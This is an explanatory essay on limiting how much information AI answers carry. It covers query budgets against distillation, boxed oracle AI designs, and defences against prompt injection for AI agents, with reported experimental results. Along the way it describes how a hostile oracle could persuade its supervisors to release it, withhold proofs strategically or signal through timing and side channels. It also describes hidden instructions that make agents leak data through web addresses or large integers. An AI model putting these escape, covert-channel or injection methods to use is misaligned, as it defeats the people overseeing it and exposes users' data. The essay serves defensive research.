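A query budget limits a total, so the provider has to decide whose questions to count together. If each account is allowed answers that leak a total of 1 bit, a person with ten accounts can get 10 bits, and so can ten people who share what they learn. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies averaged roughly 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, so a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account might hardly have slowed them. Counting is easier inside an AI agent because the developer's own software carries every message.

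Rate limits, which DNA screening systems also use, cap questions per hour or day. They slow a hostile user down without limiting the total. At 100 checks a day, the 2,300 checks from the earlier example take 23 days. Budgets that renew have the same problem. Muralidhar and Ruggles quote Frank McSherry, another inventor of differential privacy, as calling an ε of 14 per day in one of Apple's applications "relatively pointless". By simple addition, that allows 98 in a week.

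Statistical agencies can avoid the identity problem by attaching the budget to the data instead of to each user. The Census Bureau publishes the same tables to everyone, so people gain nothing by pooling their copies. An AI provider could do something similar if its secrets are separate. The lock system could allow a fixed number of answers about any one lock, no matter who asks, and most owners would never reach the limit. But if the secret is a general method for opening locks, every user's questions count against the same budget. Honest users would soon use it up, or a hostile user could do so to shut everyone else out.

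Even a provider that perfectly tracks its own answers misses what users learn elsewhere. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* cites a finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that date of birth, ZIP code and gender together identify almost 90% of Americans, although none of them comes close alone. Unlike differential privacy, which holds whatever else an attacker knows, information censorship holds only for the starting beliefs that the provider considered. A hostile user can improve on those beliefs by using another company's model.

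Under the leakage formula, an answer's score can depend heavily on what the user already knows. Suppose a yes/no answer halves the remaining possibilities. For a user who considers all 10,000 combinations equally likely, it raises the probability of the right one from 0.01% to 0.02%, a leakage of 0.0002. For a user who has already used another model to narrow the choice to two combinations, such an answer raises the probability from 50% to 100%, a leakage of 1. Both users receive one bit, but the second user's answer scores 5,000 times as high.

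*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from the problem that Glukhov and colleagues raised and concludes that providers need to know who is asking. A system that judges only the content of a request will refuse some legitimate users and answer some hostile ones, however strict it is. Wybitul proposes sorting the model's outputs into risk categories and releasing high-risk material only to users with suitable credentials. Most uses would need no verification. For high-risk material, an outside organisation would check the user's work email address and ask their institution to confirm the affiliation.

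The proposal doesn't include a query budget, but it would make one easier to enforce because fake affiliations are harder to obtain in bulk than fake accounts. Wybitul accepts that the proposal would also reduce users' privacy somewhat and leave access unequal. Verified colleagues could still pool their answers, so a provider might need to count queries by institution as well as by person.

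## Short answers from an oracle AI that is not trusted

When the AI system itself may be hostile, short answers can protect the people who question it. The danger in this case is what the system could achieve by choosing its answers, rather than what users could piece together from them.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an Oracle AI, which can only answer questions. It focuses on superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any human and could steer the future toward flawed goals if free to act. The paper covers physical confinement, known as boxing, and the psychological weaknesses that an Oracle could exploit in its users. According to LessWrong's online encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI*, the paper cautiously concludes that Oracles are probably safer than systems that can act freely.

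The LessWrong entry summarizes an argument by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a system that only answers questions might still manipulate people. To answer correctly, the system has to pick the few correct beliefs out of many wrong ones, which is a kind of goal. More computing power would help it reach that goal, so a capable Oracle might have a reason to give answers that lead people to supply more. The argument assumes that the system plans how to do better on future questions rather than only working out the current answer.

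*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions informal experiments in which one person played an Oracle and another played its supervisor. The "Oracle" surprisingly often talked the supervisor into releasing it. Such persuasion is much harder when the Oracle can only answer with a single "yes" or "no".

### A list of allowed answers

As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, seeks reward, and gets the highest possible reward if it escapes. At least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, so it will give that output if it can.

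A low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a list of allowed answers, none of which its designers think could lead to its release. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no". For a longer list, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that.

The Oracle's reward must also depend on one question alone. Suppose the question is which company's shares will do best next week, and L is a list of companies. People read the answer, wait a week and give the Oracle a reward between 0, for naming the worst performer, and 1, for naming the best, which ends the episode. If the Oracle also optimized for rewards from later questions, it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

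Using several Oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, so L has 2^5 = 32 entries, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But the two answers together select one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, and the designers have judged only the 32 possible halves to be safe. If nobody can tell whether the first half is right until the second arrives, both Oracles gain by completing a message that gets them released.

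Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking the first answer, rewarding the first Oracle and shutting it down before starting the second. This works only for questions that divide into parts people can check separately.

The coin-tossing argument that limits what users can learn from short answers also limits what a hostile Oracle can do with them:

chance of disaster with k yes/no answers ≤ 2^k × chance of disaster if coin tosses replaced the answers.

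If people who unknowingly relied on ten coin tosses for yes-or-no answers would cause a disaster one time in a billion, ten answers from the worst possible Oracle could raise the chance to about one in a million. The choice of question therefore matters as much as the length of the answer. A city that asks which of two sound bridge designs is better can at worst end up with the worse one. If it asks the Oracle to spell out a new design bit by bit, the limit on answer length soon gives no protection, because the Oracle chooses the design.

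Some short answers also come true because the Oracle gave them. If the Oracle names a company and investors rush to buy its shares, that company may do best as a result. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this *performativity* and counts it among the fundamental problems with oracle predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

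### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, doesn't limit the length of answers. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the Oracle's answer from everyone and later rewards the Oracle for how accurately it predicted what happened. The rest of the time, the Oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer. The Oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, and does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

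That prediction can be wrong once people read it. In a simulation with 26 fictional companies, public forecasts partly fulfilled themselves, so a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The Oracle's error fell to zero when its answers were hidden but not when they were public. The design also works only for questions that a machine can score. The Oracle can usefully answer whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

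### One bit from a proof checker

Both these designs depend on the Oracle responding to its reward as the designers intended. The proposed Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle does not depend on the AI's motives in this way. It is named after the standard axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics.

People write down a theorem, and an AI in a sealed computer tries to prove it. A simple program checks every step of the proof and outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. The operators then destroy the AI and its unread proof.

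An ordinary yes/no Oracle can lie with either answer, but here the AI cannot produce a false 1 if the checker works. A 1 means that a proof exists, while a 0 means only that the AI did not supply one. The theorem may be false, the proof may be too hard to find, or the AI may have held it back. The AI controls only whether people learn a fact that was already true before they switched it on.

The same setup works for any question in NP, because a checker can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence. For example, if a school asks whether any timetable meets its rules, the AI submits a timetable, the checker tests it, and the school learns only that a valid timetable exists.

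Confirming a "no" is harder, because no known kind of short evidence would show, for every such problem, that no timetable works. Interactive proofs instead use a series of random questions, at least one of which a bluffer would probably get wrong. Suppose someone claims they can tell two brands of cola apart. A skeptic who tastes no difference can secretly choose one at random, pour it and ask which it is. If the skeptic does this 20 times, a bluffer has about a one in a million chance of being right every time.

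The randomness is essential, because interactive proofs with a predictable questioner can't settle any problem outside NP. With random questions, they can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. These include perfect play in generalized versions of many games. The AI still has to be able to find the answer.

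### Getting a whole design out of the box

People can use these proven yes/no answers to extract a full design, much as a hostile user extracts a timetable. Suppose engineers want the shortest description of a circuit that meets a formal specification, and they know it is under 1,000 bits long. They can find its exact length with about ten questions. If it is 600 bits long, they can then find the description itself with 600 more questions, asking each time whether the next bit can be 0.

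The engineers get the numerically first of the shortest descriptions that work, and their own specification determines which one that is. The AI doesn't choose any of the 600 bits, so getting this many answers does no harm in itself. If the system were trusted and the user hostile, the number of answers would be the danger.

This protection requires the AI to prove each "no" as well as each "yes". If the engineers treated a missing proof as a "no", the AI could withhold a proof whenever it wanted the next bit to be 1, and so steer them to any working circuit it chose.

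Even with full proofs, the circuit might have a harmful property that nobody thought to rule out in the specification, although the AI could not have chosen the circuit because of that property. It is also unclear how much extra work the interactive proofs would require, since showing that no working description starts with a certain string of bits may be much harder than finding one working circuit. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies to AI safety "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs, which are meant to keep the work manageable for both sides.

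### Strategic silence

The AI can still choose which questions to leave unanswered. If a company plans to build whichever of two machines is shown to be possible, the AI can steer it toward the second by withholding a proof for the first. If 1 stands for a proof and 0 for no proof, the AI's answers to k questions can form up to 2^k patterns, as many as an ordinary yes/no Oracle's, but no pattern can contain a 1 for a false claim.

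The AI could also send a signal through the time it takes to reply. The operators can prevent this by releasing every result exactly at a set deadline and treating a late proof as no proof.

An AI that withholds answers is harder to deal with. The operators could stop using an AI that seems to be holding back, or compare several AIs on problems of different difficulty, but both require some idea of what each AI could have solved, and people can be badly wrong about that. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as pointing out that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035, so a boxed AI that had found the proof and withheld it would have aroused no suspicion.

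Another defense is for people to decide all their questions in advance, including what they will ask after each possible result. The AI's silence can then only determine which of their already approved plans they follow. But they may not be able to think of a complete plan worth carrying out.

### Is such a system safe but useless?

Critics of the provability oracle accept that it might be safe but doubt it would be worth building. Many proponents of boxed AI hope to use it to protect the world from other, more dangerous AI systems, and learning that a theorem is provable would rarely help with that.

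The critics add that in AI safety theory, finding the right theorem to prove takes far more work than proving it. They estimate that such an oracle could advance some fields of mathematics by decades but AI safety theory by only weeks or months. If the AI suggested theorems itself, it would have many more ways to influence how people design later AI systems.

One reply is that decades of progress in mathematics would be valuable in themselves. The critics mostly agree, but doubt that this progress would make a dangerous AI system elsewhere less likely.

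The extraction method is a better reply because it can provide proofs as well as software and hardware that meet a specification. Researchers could also use it to search for AI models that are easy to inspect, if they could define "easy to inspect" mathematically.

That condition limits the reply, because people can specify a circuit precisely but nobody knows how to write a specification for a safe AI system. The objection is weak for well-defined engineering problems but strong for the goals that first made people interested in boxed AI. Extraction works just as well for a hostile user who can specify what they want, so a box that protects people from the AI doesn't protect them from hostile users.

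### What one bit would have told mathematicians about the Riemann hypothesis

Discussions of the provability oracle used the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, as an example of a statement to ask about. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

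On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Claude was not in a sealed box and the proof is public, so readers can compare what mathematicians received with what a 1 from a provability oracle would have given them.

An answer of 1 would have told mathematicians that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They had already proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then...", and these would all have become unconditional at once. For anyone who only wanted to use the hypothesis, that one bit would have been nearly as useful as the proof. However, it would have settled only the question they asked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the released proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians would have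 had to ask about separately.

An answer of 1 would not have explained why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but at first the released proof hardly did either. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge didn't release a version in ordinary language. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he has since put its length at 60,000 pages and bet that most of the proof is unnecessary.

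Still, mathematicians can study, shorten and reuse a proof that they have. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao could tell on a first look that the proof draws on arithmetic geometry and much of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Tao had already argued that mathematicians should care less about being the first to prove something and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding better proofs of them. The provability oracle would have returned only a 1, leaving them no proof to digest. At 40 characters per line, the Lean code amounts to more than 5 billion bits, so the oracle would have withheld almost all of the information in it.

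In principle, mathematicians could extract a proof by asking more questions, just as engineers could extract a circuit. But the AI would have to prove statements such as "no proof of this length starts with these symbols", which could be far harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis. A shorter proof would need fewer questions, but the AI would still have to prove statements of this kind.

Publishing the proof also meant nobody had to trust Alpöge or Anthropic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that it proves the correct statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. If the operators of a sealed box had announced a 1 and destroyed the proof, everyone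 else would have had to trust their checker and their account, or repeat the experiment with another AI.

The communities also guarded against the proof itself by running the checks on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the files could not have affected the result. This protects computers but not readers. A provability oracle protects readers too, by destroying the proof before anyone sees it. Mathematicians would have lost a great deal in exchange for that protection, which would have been worthwhile only if they had reason to fear what an AI could do to them through 17 million lines of mathematics.

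### Running the AI under encryption

Limiting an AI's official answer doesn't stop it from sending information in other ways, such as through the heat or radio waves its computer gives off. In 2010, Paul Christiano proposed closing these side channels with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

Under this proposal, the AI runs entirely under encryption. Without the key, no one can distinguish its calculations from those of a harmless program, so the AI cannot use them to send a recognizable signal. Its task is to write a new AI that is verifiably friendly to humans. An automatic test, also encrypted, checks the new AI, and the operators decrypt only the verdict. If the new AI passes, it replaces the old one and may send a message to the outside.

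The encryption restricts side channels, and the test determines which system gets to communicate. The operators still have to keep their key out of the AI's reach, and nobody has a test for whether an AI is friendly. If a computer can already check a problem's solutions, the box could release the solution itself. But if there are several valid solutions, the AI can choose which one people see.

Another obstacle is the extra computation. *FHE can't save us* estimates that this kind of encryption requires 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as working with unencrypted data, and that even several breakthroughs in hardware and algorithms would leave an overhead of 10 to 100 times, which no company would accept voluntarily. Multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds. The post also warns that whoever held the keys would have dangerous power over everyone else. Several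 countries or institutions could share the keys and the computing, but that would increase the computation roughly another 100 times.

### Scientist AI

Boxing is meant to contain an AI that may already be hostile. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues instead propose training an AI that never develops goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes their design, called Scientist AI, and compares it to earlier ideas for AI oracles. The system would answer with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a statement is true.

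Probabilities are not especially short answers. A probability given to six decimal places can take about a million values, so it can carry about 20 bits, and a hostile system could hide a message in the last digits. Rounding to whole percentages would reduce the capacity to less than seven bits. The safety of Scientist AI therefore has to come mainly from how developers train it.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose two restrictions on training. The first is to present most training text as a record of who claimed what, so the system learns that an author wrote "I must survive" without learning to write or pursue such things itself. The system separately estimates whether each claim is true. The second is *consequence-invariance*, which means that training never rewards the system for what happens after people receive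 its predictions. The system learns only to explain a fixed set of data, so influencing the world can't improve its score.

This is a direct response to the argument that any Oracle will want more computing power to answer better. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system could develop hidden goals by accident, but argue that this is very unlikely. They consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, and prove that, under their assumptions,

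chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training favors some predictors over others. C is the most training could multiply that share by. If one predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that they are, but have not measured either for a real system. They also haven't yet built the method that would sort the data into claims and facts.

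Separate code decides whether to release each answer. It queries the predictor for the probability that the answer will cause specific harms and returns "no prediction" if the risk is too much higher than that of staying silent. To get past this check, a dangerous predictor would have to understate the harm consistently across many questions. Bengio claims in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The predictor can still stay silent, as the provability oracle can, but a predictor without goals would have no reason to do so strategically.

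Even an honest predictor can affect the outcome it predicts, a problem called performativity. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a startup founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 10% might scare them off and so prove accurate, while a forecast of 90% might attract enough money to prove accurate as well. The predictor therefore influences the company's future by choosing which accurate forecast to give. The counterfactual Oracle avoids this choice by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, but the founder knows that this isn't her situation.

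Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to code that people can audit. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities that a mathematical rule determines in advance. In simple cases, the set runs from the chance of success without a forecast to the self-fulfilling forecast that the founder would reach by asking repeatedly. The founder gets a less precise answer, but the system cannot choose which future it encourages.

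In an interview, Wiblin tells Bengio that critics doubt Scientist AI would be as sound in practice as in theory, and worry that it could arrive too late to matter because other AI systems are advancing so quickly. Bengio now believes that developers could turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the 2026 proof doesn't cover such agents. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse either, since an honest predictor could give accurate answers to people who intend harm. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, proposes using the predictor to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

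## Narrow tools and typed answers inside AI agents

An oracle AI only answers questions, but an AI agent also acts. In an agent, a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. The available actions are called tools, and they limit what an agent can do much as a query form limits what a user can ask.

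Suppose a library wants an agent to renew loans. If the agent can run any command on the library's database, it can also look up what anyone has borrowed or delete the catalogue. The library could instead give it just two functions, "renew this loan" and "show this branch's opening hours". The agent could still renew a stranger's loan if it chooses the loan number, so the library's software should check that each loan belongs to the logged-in member.

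A full command line gives an agent even broader access than a database, because it can run any program on the computer. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with functions that open one folder, run commands from a fixed list or contact websites from a fixed list.

### Two narrow tools can make a broad one

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a component should have only the authority it needs for its current task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain that this principle is harder to apply to agents because they choose their own plans. An agent preparing a report could process records on the user's computer or send them to an online service, and only the second plan needs permission to share them.

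Permissions that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose an agent can read its user's diary and open web pages but can't send messages. A web address can contain text, and a website's owner can see which addresses visitors request. If the agent opens an address ending in "surprise-party-friday", the owner learns about the party.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes a similar agent that looks up its user's account number, reads an email and summarizes it. The agent can also open web pages, although the task never requires this. An instruction hidden in the email could make the agent open a web address that contains the account number. Taking away the web tool when the agent reads the email prevents this without affecting the task.

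Dongol proved a general version of this result. If the software permanently removes every tool that a hidden instruction could use as soon as the agent first reads outside text, the agent leaks no more than it would if its model ignored all hidden instructions. The proof assumes that each hidden instruction triggers only one action, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. Removing the tools later isn't enough. An agent that reads an email containing a hidden instruction, and then a private record, could send out the record before it loses the ability to send messages.

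The drawback is that the agent can't reply to an email it has just read. Asking the user for approval avoids this, but the approval has to be narrow too, allowing the agent to send only the exact message the user approved. If the user approves "the next email", a hidden instruction can make the agent send something else.

### Keeping outside text away from the model that acts

Hidden instructions of this kind are called indirect prompt injection, and they work because an ordinary agent's model reads them together with the user's request. Developers can add software that detects suspicious text or train models to resist the instructions, but neither defense is fully reliable. Dongol cites a study in which attackers got past twelve recent defenses by adapting to them.

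In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, while a privileged model chooses the actions without seeing that text. The quarantined model's output is stored under a label, so the privileged model can give the command "send summary 1 to my manager" but can't read the summary. If an email contains the instruction "forward this inbox to me", the quarantined model may try to follow it, but without tools it can at worst write a bad summary.

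Strict separation works only for tasks in which the privileged model can plan every step without knowing what the outside text says. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call such tasks data independent. "Summarize my last three emails and send the summary to my manager" is data independent, but "if any of my last three emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar" isn't, because the privileged model has to know whether there was a request. Fixing a bug from a user's report is an extreme case of a task that isn't data independent. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested strict separation on 232 bugs, and the agent fixed none of them.

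### Answers that cannot contain an instruction

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model sends typed answers to the privileged one. An answer can be an integer, a decimal number, true or false, a choice from a list that the designer wrote in advance, or a short collection of these. Free text can't cross, so a sentence such as "delete all files" can't reach the privileged model.

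They built three agents this way and compared each with an ordinary version. The first shops on WebShop, a simulated online store with about 1.2 million products, to which the researchers added customer reviews. In the protected version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model receives the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page. The attack was an instruction to leave the page, placed in one review of the right product.

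The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. It also passes along a description of the meeting, which the privileged model cannot read. The privileged model compares the times with its user's calendar, then either books a meeting or has a separate model write a reply. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's whole calendar.

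The third agent fixes bugs in real software, using 180 problems from SWE-bench Lite. Its quarantined model reads the bug report, explores the code and returns:

- the type of bug, from a list of about 50
- the expected size of the fix, from a list of three
- a list of suspicious passages of code, each with a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug".

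A planning model that hasn't seen the bug report uses this information to write three plans. Another model, which has seen the report, compares the plans in pairs and returns only the number of the best one. The privileged model then carries out that plan. The attack was an instruction, placed at the end of the bug report, to create an unrelated file.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary version | Tasks completed, protected version | Successful attacks, ordinary version | Successful attacks, protected version |
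|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The scheduling agent lost nothing because a list of times is almost all it needs from an email. The shopping result is weaker evidence that typed answers are enough. WebShop scores purchases by whether they match the requested features and price, so the added reviews may have mattered little. The privileged model still reads the seller's description as ordinary text, so this design doesn't protect against a malicious seller.

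The bug-fixing agent fixed about 42 fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural language in bug reports. For example, a user might report that a program should print dates before 1900 with four-digit years. The typed version of this report could identify the faulty lines and classify the bug as an incorrect conversion, but the privileged model would have to guess what the program should print. Choosing what to include in the typed reports also took considerable testing on a separate set of bugs.

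### Well-formed answers can be false

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still mislead the privileged model. A bug report could cause the quarantined model to point to the wrong file with a valid integer. They treat this as a different problem from prompt injection, so the zeros in the table mean only that the agents never carried out the hidden instructions.

The harm a false answer does depends on how the agent uses it. In the shopping design, one dishonest review can hardly move the median of fifty scores, but someone who writes most of the reviews can set it. In the bug-fixing design, an attacker may control the model that picks the best plan, but that model can only choose among three plans written by a model the attacker couldn't reach.

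Restricting which actions an agent can take doesn't help if an attacker controls the details of an allowed action. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a defense in which an isolated planner, which receives only the user's request, checks each proposed action. If the user asks the agent to "pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that paying is appropriate, but it can't check the amount or the recipient, and an attacker could supply both in the correct format.

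A typed answer can also be false because none of the allowed options is true. If an email says "maybe we should talk at some point", a model that has to answer true or false to "is this a meeting request?" can only guess. The quarantined model in *SPA* (2026) reports failure when it can't complete its task, if the designer included that option.

Text that the privileged model passes along unread can still reach it later. The scheduling agent copies the other person's description of the meeting into the calendar, which its privileged model reads. Unless the software tracks where that description came from, the privileged model could receive it as trusted text the next time the user wants to arrange a meeting. Jacob and colleagues evaluated each email exchange separately, so their experiment wouldn't have detected this.

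### Ranking answers by how much they can carry

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted based on where it came from, and records who may see it. Anything the model writes after reading untrusted data also counts as untrusted, and the software blocks important actions, such as payments, that result from untrusted data.

These labels alone would block any action that depends on an email. FIDES therefore adds the data's type to the label and ranks types by how much information they can carry. True/false ranks lowest, followed by a choice from a fixed list and then free text, which can carry an unlimited amount. A security policy can then let an untrusted true/false answer influence an action while blocking untrusted text.

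For the calendar task, the privileged model fetches the three emails in sealed form and has the quarantined model check whether they contain a meeting request and return true or false. The privileged model reads this one-bit answer, which is the only information from the emails that influences its plan. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another envelope, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

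Even an answer with little capacity can do damage. Costa and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model could also choose among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email. That choice carries less than 1.6 bits, but an attacker could write an email that gets the model to choose forwarding. The designer has to make sure that every option would be acceptable if an attacker chose it.

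Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injection attacks. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 attacks. With the labels enforced, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any, but both became less useful. When there were no attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings without enforcement and 42% with it. FIDES completed 50% with enforcement. Many of the failures were correct refusals. In banking, for example, several tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the labels are meant to prevent.

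This test doesn't show how well the ranking of types works. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them.

### How the capacity comes back

Jacob and colleagues allow integers because a number can't be an instruction. By FIDES's measure, however, a large integer can hold as much information as a paragraph. An integer of up to 100 digits can take 10^100 values, or about 332 bits, which is enough for 41 characters of text at 8 bits each. A list of 100 numbers from 0 to 255 can represent any 100-character message in a standard character encoding.

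The privileged model would have to decode those numbers and then follow the result as an instruction, and nothing normally prompts it to do either. Jacob and colleagues still recommend a small maximum list length to prevent such decoding, but in their scheduling and bug-fixing designs the quarantined model sets the list's length. If a program has 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each, one suspicious passage can carry about 34 bits, so twenty could carry as much as 85 characters of text.

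Designers can remove much of this capacity without losing anything useful. The scheduling experiment used one-hour slots from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. every day, or 63 a week. A list of 20 slots in any order, with repeats, can carry almost 120 bits. If the software sorts the list and deletes repeats, the list can carry at most 63 bits, however long it is, because each slot is either on it or not. The shopping agent's medians together carry less than 9 bits, regardless of the number of reviews.

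Repeated questions are harder to control. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, it gives the result the higher-ranking of their types. A thousand true/false answers combined therefore still rank as true/false, although together they can carry 1,000 bits. To limit that total, the software would have to count answers, as a query budget does.

Because the privileged model writes the questions, an attacker who controls only the answers can't request more questions. This protection can fail when a task needs free text. If the agent needs a street name from an email, it could ask for the name one letter at a time, with each answer limited to the 26 letters of the alphabet. Every answer would have an acceptable type, but the attacker would have written the resulting text.

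Twin Agent, a later design by some of the same researchers, limits the length of messages but not their type. One model reads the untrusted text and sends the model that acts a short hint before each step, usually of at most 100 characters. A detector blocks suspicious hints. With GPT-5.2, this agent fixed 62.5% of bugs, compared with 61.2% for an unprotected one, and the success rate of standard attacks fell from 97.0% to zero. Jacob and colleagues used a somewhat different set of bugs, but short hints seem to preserve much more of a bug report than typed answers do.

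In exchange, Twin Agent gives up the guarantee that no instruction can cross from the model that reads untrusted text. Its designers assume that attackers need long messages to override a strong model. When they wrote attacks specifically for Twin Agent, the reading model could always be made to pass on a malicious hint, and 4.7% of the attacks succeeded. Longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack. Protection roughly doubled the cost of each bug fix at hint limits of 50 and 100 characters.

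### Secrets can leave through narrow answers

The quarantined model's answers can also leak private information. Dongol points out that an attacker who controls this model can make its answers depend on anything it receives, including secrets. If it receives both a stranger's email and the user's diary, the stranger's email could make it answer "true" only if the user is away on Friday. The stranger learns this if the agent then does something visible, such as replying. The privileged model should therefore give the quarantined model only the private data that the question requires.

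An agent can also leak information through side channels that fixed formats leave open. Those listed in *AgenticOS* (2026) include the timing of the agent's requests, the length of its outputs and its choice among acceptable wordings. Fixed timing and padded outputs reduce these leaks but don't eliminate them. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) notes that an agent able to choose whether to send a message can always leak one bit through that choice.

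Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) found in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that even the changes an agent declines to make to a shared document can reveal private information. Their defense, FlowSeal, checks everything the agent writes or shares, using software that the agent's model can't switch off. Against one type of attack, it reduced the leak rate for private items from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best competing defense.

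### Fitting the tools to the task

An agent that summarizes one email and sends another needs different tools at different times. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes choosing the agent's tools again at every step. A risky tool appears only if it is on the best path to the user's goal and a trusted step has authorized it. For example, the tool for sending email stays hidden until the agent has confirmed the recipient.

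To find the best path, the software gives each possible plan a score and picks the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

Reading adds no risk, a reversible change adds 1, and an irreversible action, such as sending or deleting, adds 4. The designer chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid each point of risk. A one-step plan with an irreversible action scores 1 + 4λ and a six-step plan with only risk-free actions scores 6, so the software picks the six-step plan when λ is above 1.25.

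In a simulation with 100 tools, Iyer and Babu used a program that obeyed every hidden instruction it could. These attacks always succeeded when all the tools were visible. They succeeded 25% of the time when the software showed only the tools needed for the next step, and never when risky tools also required authorization. Seven real language models had the same success rates under both restrictions. The 25% reflects the test's design, in which 20 of the 80 tasks offered a dangerous shortcut, so it doesn't indicate how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

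With the authorization requirement, the models processed 17% more tokens (pieces of text). The requirement also blocked useful work when λ was too low. At 0.5, the software kept choosing shortcuts that it then refused to authorize, and the agent failed half of the tasks that needed a risky tool. At 2, the agent failed none of those tasks. When attackers could forge the authorization, their success rate returned to 25%. The method doesn't restrict what the agent does with a tool after authorization. Iyer and Babu also acknowledge that rating tools one at a time misses dangerous combinations.

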